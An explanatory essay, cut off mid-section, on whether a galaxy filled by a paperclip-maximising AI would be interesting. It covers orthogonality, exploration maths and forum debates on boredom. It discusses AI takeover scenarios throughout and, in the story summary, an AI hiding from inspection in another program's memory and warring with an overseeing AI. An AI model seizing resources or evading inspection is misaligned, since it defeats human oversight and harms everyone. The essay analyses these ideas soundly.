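# Would a universe filled by an optimising AI be interesting, and can "interesting" be defined without a theory of value?

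## What is being asked?

In 2022 someone asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence would probably kill everyone, what would happen after it did. Would the AI that used up every reachable resource be "the boring paperclip kind"? Or might it break into shards with varied motives "that we might find amusing or cool in some way", because neural networks are opaque and coordinating across light-years is difficult? Yudkowsky answered "Yep and nope respectively". *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the exchange, and its author was puzzled by his confidence.

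Some people, like the questioner, hope that if an AI with a goal nobody would have chosen takes over the future, the result will at least be interesting. Others expect the same thing repeated forever. The two groups disagree partly about how such an AI would behave and partly about what "interesting" means, and the second disagreement is easy to miss.

### An agent that fills the universe

Both camps have in mind a universe-filling optimiser, an agent that turns all the matter and energy it can reach to the service of one fixed goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which therefore converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. (Accounts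 of the origin differ. The wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea to a mailing-list message by Yudkowsky, while *Paperclip Maximizer* (2022), an older text of the wiki entry, credits Bostrom.)

"Goal" has a fairly exact meaning here. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, set out a bare decision procedure with four parts: a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number. His example is a person whose sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives gets 1 and the outcome in which she dies gets 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The procedure multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each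 action, and picks the action with the largest total, its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a), summed over all outcomes o

Penicillin scores 0.9 and no penicillin scores 0.3, so the person gives the penicillin.

For a paperclip maximiser, the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. A clip weighs about a gram and the stars of the Milky Way roughly 10^41 kilograms, so a fully converted galaxy would hold up to about 10^44 clips. Suppose the agent can either run one factory, which yields a trillion clips for certain, or try to convert the galaxy, with one chance in a trillion of success and no clips if it fails. The expected yield is 10^12 clips from the factory and 10^32 from the attempt, so the agent would choose the attempt. Adding a second term to the utility function need not help much. If the agent counted one point per clip and a thousand per living person, it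 would still gain by converting people into clips, because each person contains the mass of about seventy thousand.

Expansion would also require few initial resources. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pointed out that an agent able to build a self-copying space probe would need only one successful launch to obtain a large part of the observable universe. He expected a sphere of machinery to grow at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach. Modest goals do not clearly prevent this. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use a galaxy's resources to keep checking the count. The argument assumes an agent without serious rivals, and Bostrom conceded that competition between agents of similar power complicates it in ways that nobody yet understands well.

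Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so more or less any degree of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, even counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. This is his reply to the objection that such a clever agent would not want anything so stupid. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is useful for whatever goal the agent has. If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, learning alone will not make an agent give up paperclips. But the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, the agent might never form those beliefs, or might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. Philosophers who reserve the word "rational" for agents that respond to moral reasons can call the paperclip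 maximiser irrational, but it would be just as good at making paperclips. The thesis establishes only that such combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and leaves open how likely any given goal is and how hard it would be to install one on purpose.

We also shouldn't expect the agent to outgrow its goal. It judges every proposed change to itself by the goal it has now, and if it stopped wanting paperclips, there would be fewer paperclips. Bostrom lists exceptions, several of them social. For example, an agent may change its goals to win the trust of others, or because others have preferences about its goals. These social exceptions would not apply to an agent alone in its galaxy.

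Paperclips are this agent's terminal value, meaning that it wants them for their own sake. Everything else it pursues has only instrumental value, as a means to more paperclips. Instrumental values change with beliefs about what leads to what. Someone who wants to give their sister penicillin because they expect it to cure her would stop wanting to if they came to believe that it causes pneumonia. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser spreading across the galaxy would do a great deal of physics and engineering and carefully protect its own existence, but it would give up any of these if doing so yielded more paperclips. Much of the difficulty with "interesting" arises because the parts of such a future that a human onlooker would be most likely to enjoy are, for the agent, only means to paperclips.

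Real minds may not optimise a fixed function. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* page warns that the concept of a terminal value does not apply usefully to all AIs, and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things. One commenter under the 2022 post doubted the idea of a single all-powerful agent that optimises a fixed function for eternity, since human values do not seem to work like that. Such an agent is still the right case to begin with, because it seems to offer the least hope of anything interesting.

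### What "worthless" could mean

Most people would call the paperclip maximiser's goal worthless, and the word needs a standard. One option is present opinion. Sotala and Gloor (2017) use the term "value extinction" for a future in which an AI is in control and acts on values that every human now alive would consider worthless. Philosophers press further and ask what makes anything worth having. An answer to that is a theory of value, and much of the work on the subject concerns well-being, or what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes these main positions:

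- Hedonism: what is good for someone is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
- Desire theories: what is good for someone is the fulfilment of that person's desires.
- Objective list theories: certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and their goodness does not consist merely in pleasure or in satisfied desire.
- Perfectionism: things earn a place on the list because they perfect human nature.

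Welfarism is the further claim that well-being is the only value. Someone who rejects it can hold that beauty, for instance, is good without being good for anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a world that contains one Vermeer painting and no one to look at it. Someone who thinks this world is better than an empty one already accepts that something can have value without an audience, and might also accept that something can be interesting without one.

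### Four questions in one word

In the single case considered here, an optimiser from Earth has crossed the Milky Way, taken apart the stars and planets, and turned almost all of them into identical paperclips. Some of the machinery remains to protect the paperclips. It keeps an archive of the physics and engineering that the project needed, because the archive helps with that protection enough to justify the matter it uses. No human is alive. Is this galaxy interesting?

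Whether such a universe would be interesting depends on who is observing it. The only possible observer inside it is the optimiser, along with any copies it has made. Paperclips matter to it more than anything else, but something can matter to an agent without interesting it, and this agent may have no experiences at all. Bostrom left open in 2003 whether an artificial intellect would have an inner life. An astronomer in another galaxy who saw the stars of this one go out in an expanding ball would presumably find that more interesting than anything else they were studying. A person imagining the scene today is also an outside observer, and probably finds it striking at first and then monotonous. Alternatively, "interesting" may describe a property of the arrangement itself, regardless of anyone's reaction, as with the unseen Vermeer. By that standard the archive may be interesting, but the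 paperclips are much less so, since a description of one clip and a count covers nearly all of them.

A commenter under the 2022 post asked why anyone would care whether things interesting to humans happen in a future with no humans to be interested. The reply was that other beings, like humans in some relevant respects, might carry human values onward, and that "interesting" had only meant "valuable by our lights in some respect, even if only slightly". The person replying also preferred a future with a happy civilisation of AIs to an empty one full of paperclips. The commenter accepted this and explained that some people in the same circles had claimed that a world is better for containing things that are interesting "in the literal sense", even if no conscious being ever takes an interest in them. The commenter had assumed that the post made the same claim.

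So one participant was using "interesting" as a mild word for "good", and meant that the paperclip galaxy lacked happiness. The other took the word literally. An unread archive of deep physics may be enough to make the galaxy interesting in the literal sense, but in the first sense it counts only if people would value knowledge that no one has. If each paperclip were replaced with a small contented mind, all of them identical, the galaxy could well be good but uninteresting. Anyone who cares about happiness would find plenty of value in it, but it would be the same thing repeated 10^44 times. People ordinarily distinguish the two senses. An earthquake interests people who wish it had never happened, and most pleasant afternoons would bore a spectator. Even the literal claim includes a value judgement, since the people who make it say that it is *better* for interesting things to exist. Unlike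 the first participant, they suppose that they can identify the interesting things beforehand. It is a hard problem whether anyone can do that without some prior view of what is good.

The verdict also depends on when one looks. The paperclips are the end of a process, and another commenter in the thread was plainly thinking of that process when they admitted to an instinctive "wow cool" at the thought of warp drives and Dyson spheres, which are shells of collectors that catch a star's light. The commenter added that this was a first reaction and not a large amount of utility. The conquest of the Milky Way would have some variety. Bostrom expected the rate of growth to rise roughly with the square of time while the probes filled their home planet, to fluctuate as they reached the neighbouring planets and stars, and to become more nearly linear as they filled the galaxy's disc. But the conquest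 would be short, since probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the far side of the disc in less than a million years, and the paperclips might then lie there for many billions. Someone could therefore call this history interesting if they judged it by its best episode, but not if they averaged over its whole length.

Another participant agreed that spheres of AI control spreading at close to the speed of light were "at least slightly cool", but then had doubts, because the idea of a space empire already reflects much of what people care about. Merely efficient behaviour on the largest scale might be really boring and have none of the features that make such engineering attractive in fiction. This worry is fair, and it applies to the process as much as to the paperclips.

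The question also leaves open how much of interest the universe must contain. One commenter called "somewhat interesting" a very low bar and wanted to distinguish it from a near miss, in which an AI's goal keeps some human values but not others, so a lot of what people care about might survive. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in William MacAskill's 2025 series *Better Futures*, draws a comparable distinction for value in general. It separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a future of near-zero value, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that. Suppose that the archive and its guards make up a billionth of the galaxy's mass and that every gram of them is fascinating. The galaxy then contains something interesting, but almost nothing compared with what the same matter could have supported.

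The original questioner asked only that the universe be interesting "in some way", and granted in a parenthesis Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, meaning that a future lacking even one part of human values may lose nearly all its worth. The post that took up the exchange set a higher standard. Its author asked why training should not produce a near miss, and concluded that such goals are far too rare among the simple ones for training to find by chance. That argument addresses the agent's goal but not the by-products of a dull goal, such as the archive, which Yudkowsky's "nope" also has to cover.

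## Would an optimiser with an alien goal keep trying new things?

An agent with almost any goal would have to experiment. A paperclip maximiser that stuck with the first furnace that worked, for example, would never find out that another design needed half the energy. Experiments bring variety, which gives some hope to anyone who wants an AI's future to be interesting. Yudkowsky has argued against this hope since 2009, because although he agrees that the agent would experiment, he expects it to stop.

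Decision theorists call the agent's problem the trade-off between exploration (trying new options to learn how good they are) and exploitation (repeating the best option found so far). Someone who has just moved to a town should try a lot of restaurants, because they have years to go back to the good ones. On their last night before moving away, they should probably go to their favourite.

### Which repetitions bore people

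Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) puts boredom on a short list of the most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. He thought that a future without any one of them would lose most of its expected value. But it is hard to say which repetitions ought to bore us. People don't want to get bored with breathing, although they repeat the same movement for eighty years, but they do want to get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that an activity becomes boring once there is nothing new to learn from it. That explains the video game, but it implies that breathing should bore us too.

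Yudkowsky's solution was to sort activities by level. Breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics are low-level activities. They allow so little variation that nobody could avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Thinking and changing one's beliefs in response to evidence are high-level activities. Someone can do these the same way all their life and still have an immense range of things to think about, and these activities are also part of who that person is. A physicist who got bored with learning from observation and decided to believe an anonymous message board instead would be making a mistake. Between these levels are games, stories and problems, where Yudkowsky thinks people should look for novelty. The right kind of novelty lets a person learn something that their earlier insights don't cover.

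Several commenters preferred a single, simpler rule, that nobody gets bored with what they do as a means to something else. On this view, jumping in Super Mario Brothers stays fun because it gets the player onto the next platform. But the rule seems false, since people on assembly lines work for their wages and are often very bored.

Yudkowsky illustrated his own worry about levels with a story about a conscious version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program. It meets new opponents, reaches new positions and feels that it never does the same thing twice. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees that it has only ever evaluated positions, sorted the possible moves and extended the most promising one. Its games are still varied, but at this level of description it has always done the same thing. Yudkowsky called this a "cute little nightmare" and did not expect it to happen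 to anyone. A mind that could edit itself might reasonably exempt its own thought processes from boredom. Still, the story shows that whether something counts as "the same again" depends on how finely one describes it. No two paperclips have their atoms in exactly the same places, so anyone who calls a galaxy of them repetitive is assuming that such differences don't matter.

This account describes how boredom *should* work in the long run. Yudkowsky guessed that the feeling people actually have depends on cruder cues, such as how predictable something is and how much effort it seems to take. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the account fitted people at all, and asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money, status and sex keep coming.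 When they want a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

One commenter replied that Hanson was looking from too far away, and asked whether these people eat the same meal every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Another sided with Hanson, and contrasted people who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have each new Final Fantasy, a series of long story-driven games. Someone else suggested that Mario Kart players notice finer details and keep finding novelty that others miss, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*. One reply was that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, we need a different word. That seems right, because if everything people still enjoy must contain hidden novelty, no observation could count against the claim that they want novelty.

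Hanson's examples show that people enjoy far more repetition than Yudkowsky's ideal would suggest, but even the people Hanson describes have weeks that differ, so the examples don't show that anyone would be content with one identical hour for a billion years. Hanson's doubt matters most to the question of how bad a repetitive future would be. Another commenter, who thought Hanson might agree, saw no reason to avoid collapsing into "orgasmium" (matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible) once we had met our duties to everyone else. Someone with that view could be satisfied with a universe of one pleasure repeated forever. None of this affects the forecast of what an AI would do, since the AI need not share anyone's taste for novelty or repetition.

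### Exploring only while it pays

Yudkowsky bases his forecast on how human boredom evolved. Ancestors who explored did better than those who didn't, and evolution led them to explore by making sameness unpleasant. People now want novelty for its own sake, just as they want sex even when they use contraception. Something with instrumental value for genes became a terminal value for people. Every agent faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but in *In Praise of Boredom* Yudkowsky denied that every agent must therefore sometimes get bored and go exploring. Boredom is only one way of handling the trade-off, and he did not think it the most efficient.

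Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximiser to put some of its resources into harvesting stars and making paperclips, and the rest into researching better ways to do both. At every moment it would use the best method it had found. It would put a large share into research early on, because each improvement would apply to everything it did later. As the improvements got smaller, it would shift resources from research to making paperclips. Yudkowsky wondered whether people similarly become more tolerant of repetition as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

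The same reasoning applies to creatures much more likeable than a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who love video games but place no value on novelty as such. Every one of them might spend its whole life on the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever found, while machines without feelings searched for a better one. These aliens are very happy, so their civilisation must lack something other than happiness. Other aliens might value novelty but count a new shade of pixel as new, and a human visitor would find them just as dull. Still others might get bored much more easily than we do. After seeing one day of one human life, they would have no interest in the rest of us, and we would find their civilisation needlessly chaotic because they never played any game long enough to get good at it. Only aliens who got bored in much the same way as we do would be worth visiting,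 or would want to visit us.

Sixteen years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Convergent" here describes something that agents with very different goals would all end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent without any joy in discovery can still investigate things because it has worked out that knowing more will help. They therefore see a false dilemma in their opponent's argument that a mind must either enjoy discovery or never investigate anything, and so a clever mind would give itself that joy.

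What it works out is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its goal if it first learns a given fact. Suppose that a factory makes 100 paperclips a day by a known method. An untested method has a 40% chance of making 150 a day and a 60% chance of making only 60. It averages 96, so an agent that had to choose blindly would keep the old one. If the agent could find out beforehand how good the new method was, it would switch in the good case and stay put in the bad one:

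0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 = 120

The information is therefore worth 20 paperclips a day. If running a test meant giving up 500 paperclips, the agent would run it only if the factory had more than 25 days left to operate. It could make this decision without finding the answer interesting.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without human curiosity could still investigate things whose value it can't foresee. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of an unforeseen discovery, while a curious person might poke at an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find buried treasure. They reply that evolution has already tuned people's curiosity to things that tend to be worth investigating. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about the fact that their hand is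 still attached to their wrist. Another kind of mind could notice from past cases that some facts turn out to be useful in unexpected ways, and adopt a policy of checking every squawk but only the patches of ground that are easy to check. It could also revise this policy much faster than evolution revises instincts. Human curiosity is not especially well tuned. People were satisfied for a very long time with the idea that Thor throws the lightning, and students now get bored by the mathematics that really explains it.

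They also doubt that such an agent would add the feeling later. People open car doors to get into cars, and nobody wishes for a drug that would make opening car doors delightful. It wouldn't help with the shopping, and someone might get hooked on opening and closing the door. An AI that started out with a drive like curiosity might even replace it with the calculation, to save resources for its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely outcome, but allow that an AI could come out of training with exploratory instincts of its own. They are more confident that those instincts would not match human ones.

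Their example for boredom is an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. They chose cheesecake because nobody can calculate the tastiest one in advance, whereas an agent that wanted titanium cubes would know from the start exactly what to make. Given a billion galaxies, the agent might spend its first million years turning one whole galaxy into cheesecakes, never the same one twice, until it expected almost nothing from further improvements. It would then switch all at once, make the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake so far, and eat those until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, and wouldn't care. Nor would its technology suffer, since in that first galaxy it would already have tried every technique with the slightest chance of helping. (They don't expect a real AI to want only cheesecake, and think that its preferences would be wildly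 complex.)

### A billion units

We can use a simple model to calculate how much an agent should explore. The agent has a billion units of resource, and each trial of a new option uses one. Each option's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each trial adds the option's quality to the agent's score, so even mediocre options contribute. After *n* trials, the agent uses all its remaining resources to make copies of the best option it has found.

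The trials average 1/2 each. The best of *n* options has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one trial, 2/3 for two and 0.9 for nine. If N is the billion units, the expected total is

n/2 + (N − n) × n/(n + 1)

Now consider one more trial. It raises the expected quality of the best option by roughly 1/*n*², and nearly all N units benefit from the improvement, so the gain is about N/*n*². The cost is about 1/2, because a unit that would have scored nearly 1 as a copy scores 1/2 on average as a trial. After a thousand trials, the next one brings in about 1,000 units for that cost of a half. After a million, it brings in a thousandth of a unit. The agent should stop where gain and cost are equal:

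N/n² = 1/2, so n = √(2N) ≈ 44,700

That is 0.0045% of its resources. The other 99.9955% goes on a single option, repeated.

This agent fixed the number of trials in advance. An agent that checked each result before deciding whether to continue would do a little better. It would stop at the first option with a quality above about 0.99997, which would take about 31,600 trials on average. When Yudkowsky described an AI that filled the universe with its most exciting moment, over and over, one reader asked how it could be sure that it had found the best one. It could stop without being sure, once it expected further searching to lose more than it gained.

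With more resources, the agent would explore more but use a smaller share of its resources to do so. With a hundred times the resources, it would run ten times as many trials, using a tenth of the previous share. If a cheesecake weighs a kilogram and each of the billion galaxies contains 10^41 kilograms, the model implies that the cheesecake maximiser would try about 1.4 × 10^25 cheesecakes, with a total mass a little over twice that of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed it a galaxy, which is far more than the model implies.

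By contrast, an agent that gives no value to repeats never stops exploring, because its score, *n*/2, rises with every trial. It spends all billion units on new options and scores 500 million. With the first agent's plan, it would score about 22,400, because only the trials would count. The first agent would score nearly a billion with its own plan and only half that with the second agent's. Both are acting sensibly, and neither could persuade the other to change plans by pointing out a factual mistake.

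A mild dislike of repetition would change little. Suppose each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the original. If the fraction is below one half, a repeat is always worth less than an average new option, and the agent explores for ever. If it is 51%, the agent stops exploring after about 226,000 trials, or 0.02% of the total. So an agent could value every repeat at only slightly more than half the original and still fill almost all of its universe with copies.

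Human boredom is more complicated than a fixed discount. One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* observed that interest recovers with time, so strawberries every six months might stay good indefinitely. A creature with this kind of boredom doesn't need endless novelty either. If its interest in anything recovered completely after a thousand other experiences, it could find about a thousand excellent ones and cycle through them for ever. Yudkowsky's ideal rules this out because it requires something new to learn, and someone who remembers everything can't learn the same thing twice.

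### Boredom as a tool for any agent

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky on LessWrong, argued in a comment under *In Praise of Boredom* that boredom is a universal instrumental value. Searches often fail by getting stuck in one place, so any efficient searcher will avoid sampling the same region repeatedly, and from the outside this avoidance looks like boredom. To achieve nearly any large goal, an agent must do science, invent machines and build spaceships, all of which involve searching. Tyler thought the paperclip maximiser fails to get bored only because it has run out of things to search, so the example shows little about efficient optimisers in general.

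Tyler also thought that much of human boredom is already instrumental. People don't tire of food and sex as they tire of other things, so evolution can't have given them a single rate of boredom for everything. An efficient agent would be selective too. A gold-mining machine would get bored with scientific research that never led to gold, but not with digging holes. When someone objected that this was like saying efficient optimisers feel hunger whenever they need fuel, Tyler answered that he meant only the behaviour, and that whether the agent felt anything made no difference to whether its future would be worthless.

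In a 2011 talk, Yudkowsky accepted that the trade-off between exploration and exploitation has a convergent solution, but said that it leads to a future we would regard as boring and worthless. Tyler complained that he gave little argument for this. The billion-unit model provides some of the argument. Its agent explores for 44,700 trials, just as Tyler says it should, and then stops, although infinitely many options remain and some are better than the one it has chosen. Tyler is right that exploring is useful to almost any agent, but it stops being useful long before there is nothing left to explore. After that point, a dislike of repetition would make the agent do worse. Another participant in these arguments gave the example of a professional poker player on a year-long losing streak, who should keep playing the best strategy they know.

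A commenter in 2022 made a more mathematical case against the same forecast, which Yudkowsky had repeated in his essay on the fragility of value. The commenter wrote that fruit flies and the coast guard both search by Lévy flights because these are mathematically optimal. A Lévy flight is a path made up of many short moves and a few very long ones, so the searcher covers one neighbourhood well and then leaves for somewhere quite different. In one common version, moves of over a hundred metres are a tenth as frequent as moves of over ten metres, and moves of over a kilometre are a tenth as frequent again. The commenter argued that boredom approximates the best possible way of exploring, and that a superintelligent AI would have a better approximation "and therefore better boredom".

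Lévy flights work well mainly when targets are few and scattered and the searcher can't tell where they are. A fly that could see all the fruit would go straight to it, and an agent that has mapped every star in its galaxy could do the same for raw materials. Where targets stay hidden, the agent would keep going to new places, but it might do the same thing in each of them, just as a fly on a Lévy flight follows one simple rule for its whole life. If a better mind has better boredom, it is also better at knowing when to stop exploring. In the billion-unit model, the ideal agent would run 44,700 trials, while a clumsy agent might run ten million out of restlessness.

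The model put a ceiling on quality, which favours Yudkowsky, because once an option scores 0.99998 there is hardly anything left to gain. If quality instead has no upper limit, and each extra point halves the number of options that reach it, an agent with a billion units would spend about 5% of them on exploring, a thousand times as much as before. If options ten times as good are only a hundred times as rare, it would spend a third. This favours Tyler much more, since a universe that is one-third experiments would be varied, though the other two-thirds would still be copies. In models of this last kind, the agent always spends less than half its units on exploring, provided that the average option has a finite quality.

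Exploration never ends if the world keeps changing. If qualities again lie between 0 and 1, but all the old results become useless after every 10,000 units of resources used, the agent would explore for about 140 units in each round, or 1.4% of the time, for as long as it existed. If the results expired after every 100 units, the share would be about 13%. An agent with clever rivals might live in such a world, because rivals learn to counter whatever worked last time. A paperclip maximiser alone in its galaxy mostly doesn't, because the properties of steel don't change. Tyler replied that expansion through the galaxy is itself something to explore, and will take a very long time because the experiments are so big. That could keep the agent experimenting for as long as it was expanding, but it would fill its own galaxy fairly soon. Expansion into other galaxies would take far longer, though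 most of it might consist of launching copies of the same probe.

The strongest objection to Yudkowsky's view came in 2022 from someone replying to his "Yep and nope" answer, who argued that boredom did not arise for arbitrary reasons. An agent will meet situations that it can't predict, and it can prepare by working through new problems that might resemble them. It might play games that model an encounter with aliens, or the danger that its own distant parts will drift away from its goal. It would mostly gain logical information, meaning facts that it could in principle derive by thinking but hasn't yet. The case for trying new problems is an ordinary calculation of the value of information, so it should appeal to agents with almost any goal.

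Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of the premise. The agent they describe investigates minor anomalies and sets time aside for topics that look unimportant, because it has learned from experience that this is useful. They mainly dispute how much of this the agent would do, but the amount can be large. If further research would lower the chance of losing all the galaxy's 10^44 paperclips by one in a billion, the agent should be willing to give up as many as 10^35 paperclips for it, which have about the mass of fifty suns. If the research ever made the agent completely safe, it would have no reason to continue, and would turn the fifty suns into paperclips as well. But it is hard to see how an agent could establish that nothing unforeseen will ever happen to it. Until it did, it would keep working on new problems with about a billionth of its resources, which is far more than humans have ever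 had for research.

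## Would the work be interesting even if the product is not?

Some people who accept that paperclips are dull hope that making them would not be. An agent that used a billionth of its galaxy for research would still have to mine, travel and perhaps fight. The person who defended boredom as a way to prepare for the unpredictable also predicted that a paperclip maximiser's career would supply better books than all the books written on Earth so far, because the maximiser would solve harder problems with much more computing power. They thought such a future would fall far short of a good one but would probably contain more of what humans value than all of history to date. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would be there to appreciate it. We can set aside the missing readers for now and ask how eventful the career would be and how long the events would last.

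### A dull goal with a rich history

*The Last Paperclip* (2022), a short story by Logan Zoellner, makes the strongest case he could for the view that a superintelligent AI is "aligned by definition" if all we want is for it to be interesting. He did not necessarily hold this view himself. In 2051 a benevolent AI called D governs the solar system. A recluse on a distant comet wants a paperclip and orders a new AI to make some, but forgets the line of code that would give it human values. The new AI, A, hides from D's inspection in another program's memory, leaves on the recluse's ship, and reassembles itself 44 years after it was created.

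A then goes to war with D, which has grown slowly because it acts only with human approval. As A spreads over billions of light years, its parts can't stay coordinated, and their values drift. They disagree about the best design for a probe, a question that Zoellner makes unanswerable, and some of the disagreements turn into something like religious wars. Some probes explore, some fight aliens, and others herd clouds of paperclips so that they don't collapse into stars. The probes also tell each other stories, because the stories pass on useful information.

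One reader came away convinced that any AI with production on a galactic scale would be well above boring. Another thought Yudkowsky had denied only that a paperclip maximiser's universe would be interesting from within, not that someone could write a good story about it. The story's timetable also weakens the case that such a universe would be interesting. Most of the probes do nothing but make paperclips, and the last one waits beside a black hole until the hole evaporates. A black hole like the one at the centre of the Milky Way would take about 10^87 years to evaporate. Even if everything else in the story took a trillion years, that would be only one part in 10^75 of the total time.

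In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how making paperclips could produce a rich history without a war. The project would need vast amounts of steel and energy, and missions to other planets. It might also keep agents with different software so that rival approaches could compete. Arun thinks that selection among them could produce things that work like friendship and hatred. If no central authority enforced the goal, machines that put slightly more resources into copying themselves and slightly fewer into paperclips would leave more descendants, until paperclip-making became a leftover habit. Even under a central controller, some machines would go rogue, as cells do when they turn cancerous, and a few might survive because hunting them down would take too many resources. Arun's precedent is life on Earth, where evolution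 selected only for reproduction and music was among the results.

In Arun's richest case, however, the optimiser has failed. If paperclip-making is a leftover habit, nobody is maximising paperclips any more. An agent that foresaw this would work hard to prevent it, because it stood to lose most of its 10^44 paperclips.

### Perfect play

Another participant in the 2022 thread argued that a game gets less interesting to watch as the players approach perfection. Chess endgame tables now give the result of best play from every position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A program builds the tables by working backwards from every checkmate to the positions from which one side can force it. The commenter thought many of the moves looked arbitrary even after study, and that their only justification was that a search of every possibility had produced them.

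Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, often get a similar result. The designers of *Elden Ring* meant it to challenge even experts for hours. In 2022 players could finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot, which exploits a fault that flings the character across the game. Someone had also used a brute-force search of possible moves to find optimal play for *Arkanoid*, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The commenter found the search fascinating but the play empty. Finding a perfect strategy is interesting once, but afterwards players can only repeat it. Game companies delay this by changing the rules whenever players find an unbeatable trick, but nobody can change the laws of physics when an AI finds one.

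Someone else in the thread enjoyed watching speedruns and expected a paperclip maximiser to look more like a perfect run of Mario than like perfect Go. But even a fan might not want to watch the same run a hundred billion times, once for each star in the galaxy.

### Wide in the middle, narrow at the top

The commenter also described the set of possible strategies as a diamond, with few at the bottom, many in the middle and few at the top. This picture is based on research at the AI company DeepMind. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compared nine games. The height of the spinning top represents strength, and its width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles, as in rock paper scissors.

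Eight of the games were board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and small versions of Go. For each of these, the researchers created about 1,000 players by changing how far ahead a program searched and adding random variation. Some of the players tried to lose. The researchers then worked out how every player did against every other, and grouped the players with a method called Nash clustering. In games like these, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy, often a random mixture, that no opponent can beat on average. The first cluster contains every player that appears in the equilibrium mixture. The method then removes those players, finds the equilibrium among the rest to get the second cluster, and repeats until no players are left. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves fall into a single cluster. In all nine games, the clusters were biggest among players of middling strength and smaller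 among the strongest and weakest.

Human players show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used records of over a billion online games and found that circles were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

This is decent evidence about board games, but it may not apply to a galaxy, for several reasons. The Go boards were three by three and four by four, rather than the usual nineteen by nineteen. The players of the ninth game, the computer game StarCraft II, came from a system that trained each new agent to beat the earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the shape may partly reflect that training. They set out to describe games that people enjoy, and found that some games invented for theorists have a different shape. In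 Blotto, for example, each player secretly divides ten units among five fields and tries to have the larger force on as many fields as possible. Its clusters keep growing as the players get stronger, because a predictable player loses. A war over star systems could resemble Blotto at least as much as it resembles chess. Perfect play would then stay varied, although much of the variety would come from assigning the same-sized forces to different fields.

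The width of the top is also a poor guide to interest. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player begins by spelling out an identifying number with harmless stones on their own half of the board. The players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. Go therefore has an astronomical number of different strategies that hardly anyone would want to watch.

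### Programs that copy themselves

The same commenter thought that evolution under limited resources usually ends with some simple, fast copier, and gave the example of Tierra, an artificial world that the biologist Thomas Ray built inside a computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes putting one program of 80 instructions, which did nothing but copy itself, into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The programs took turns on the processor. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. About one bit flipped at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copied, so one copy in every 12 to 31 contained a mistake.

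Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One flipped bit could make a program treat its middle as its end. It then copied only its first 45 instructions, and the offspring, which had no copying routine, used a neighbour's. Some hosts became immune, and some parasites evolved ways round the immunity. Hyper-parasites then evolved that took over the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Once only hyper-parasites were left in memory, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to their own kind, until cheats of 27 instructions got in between them.

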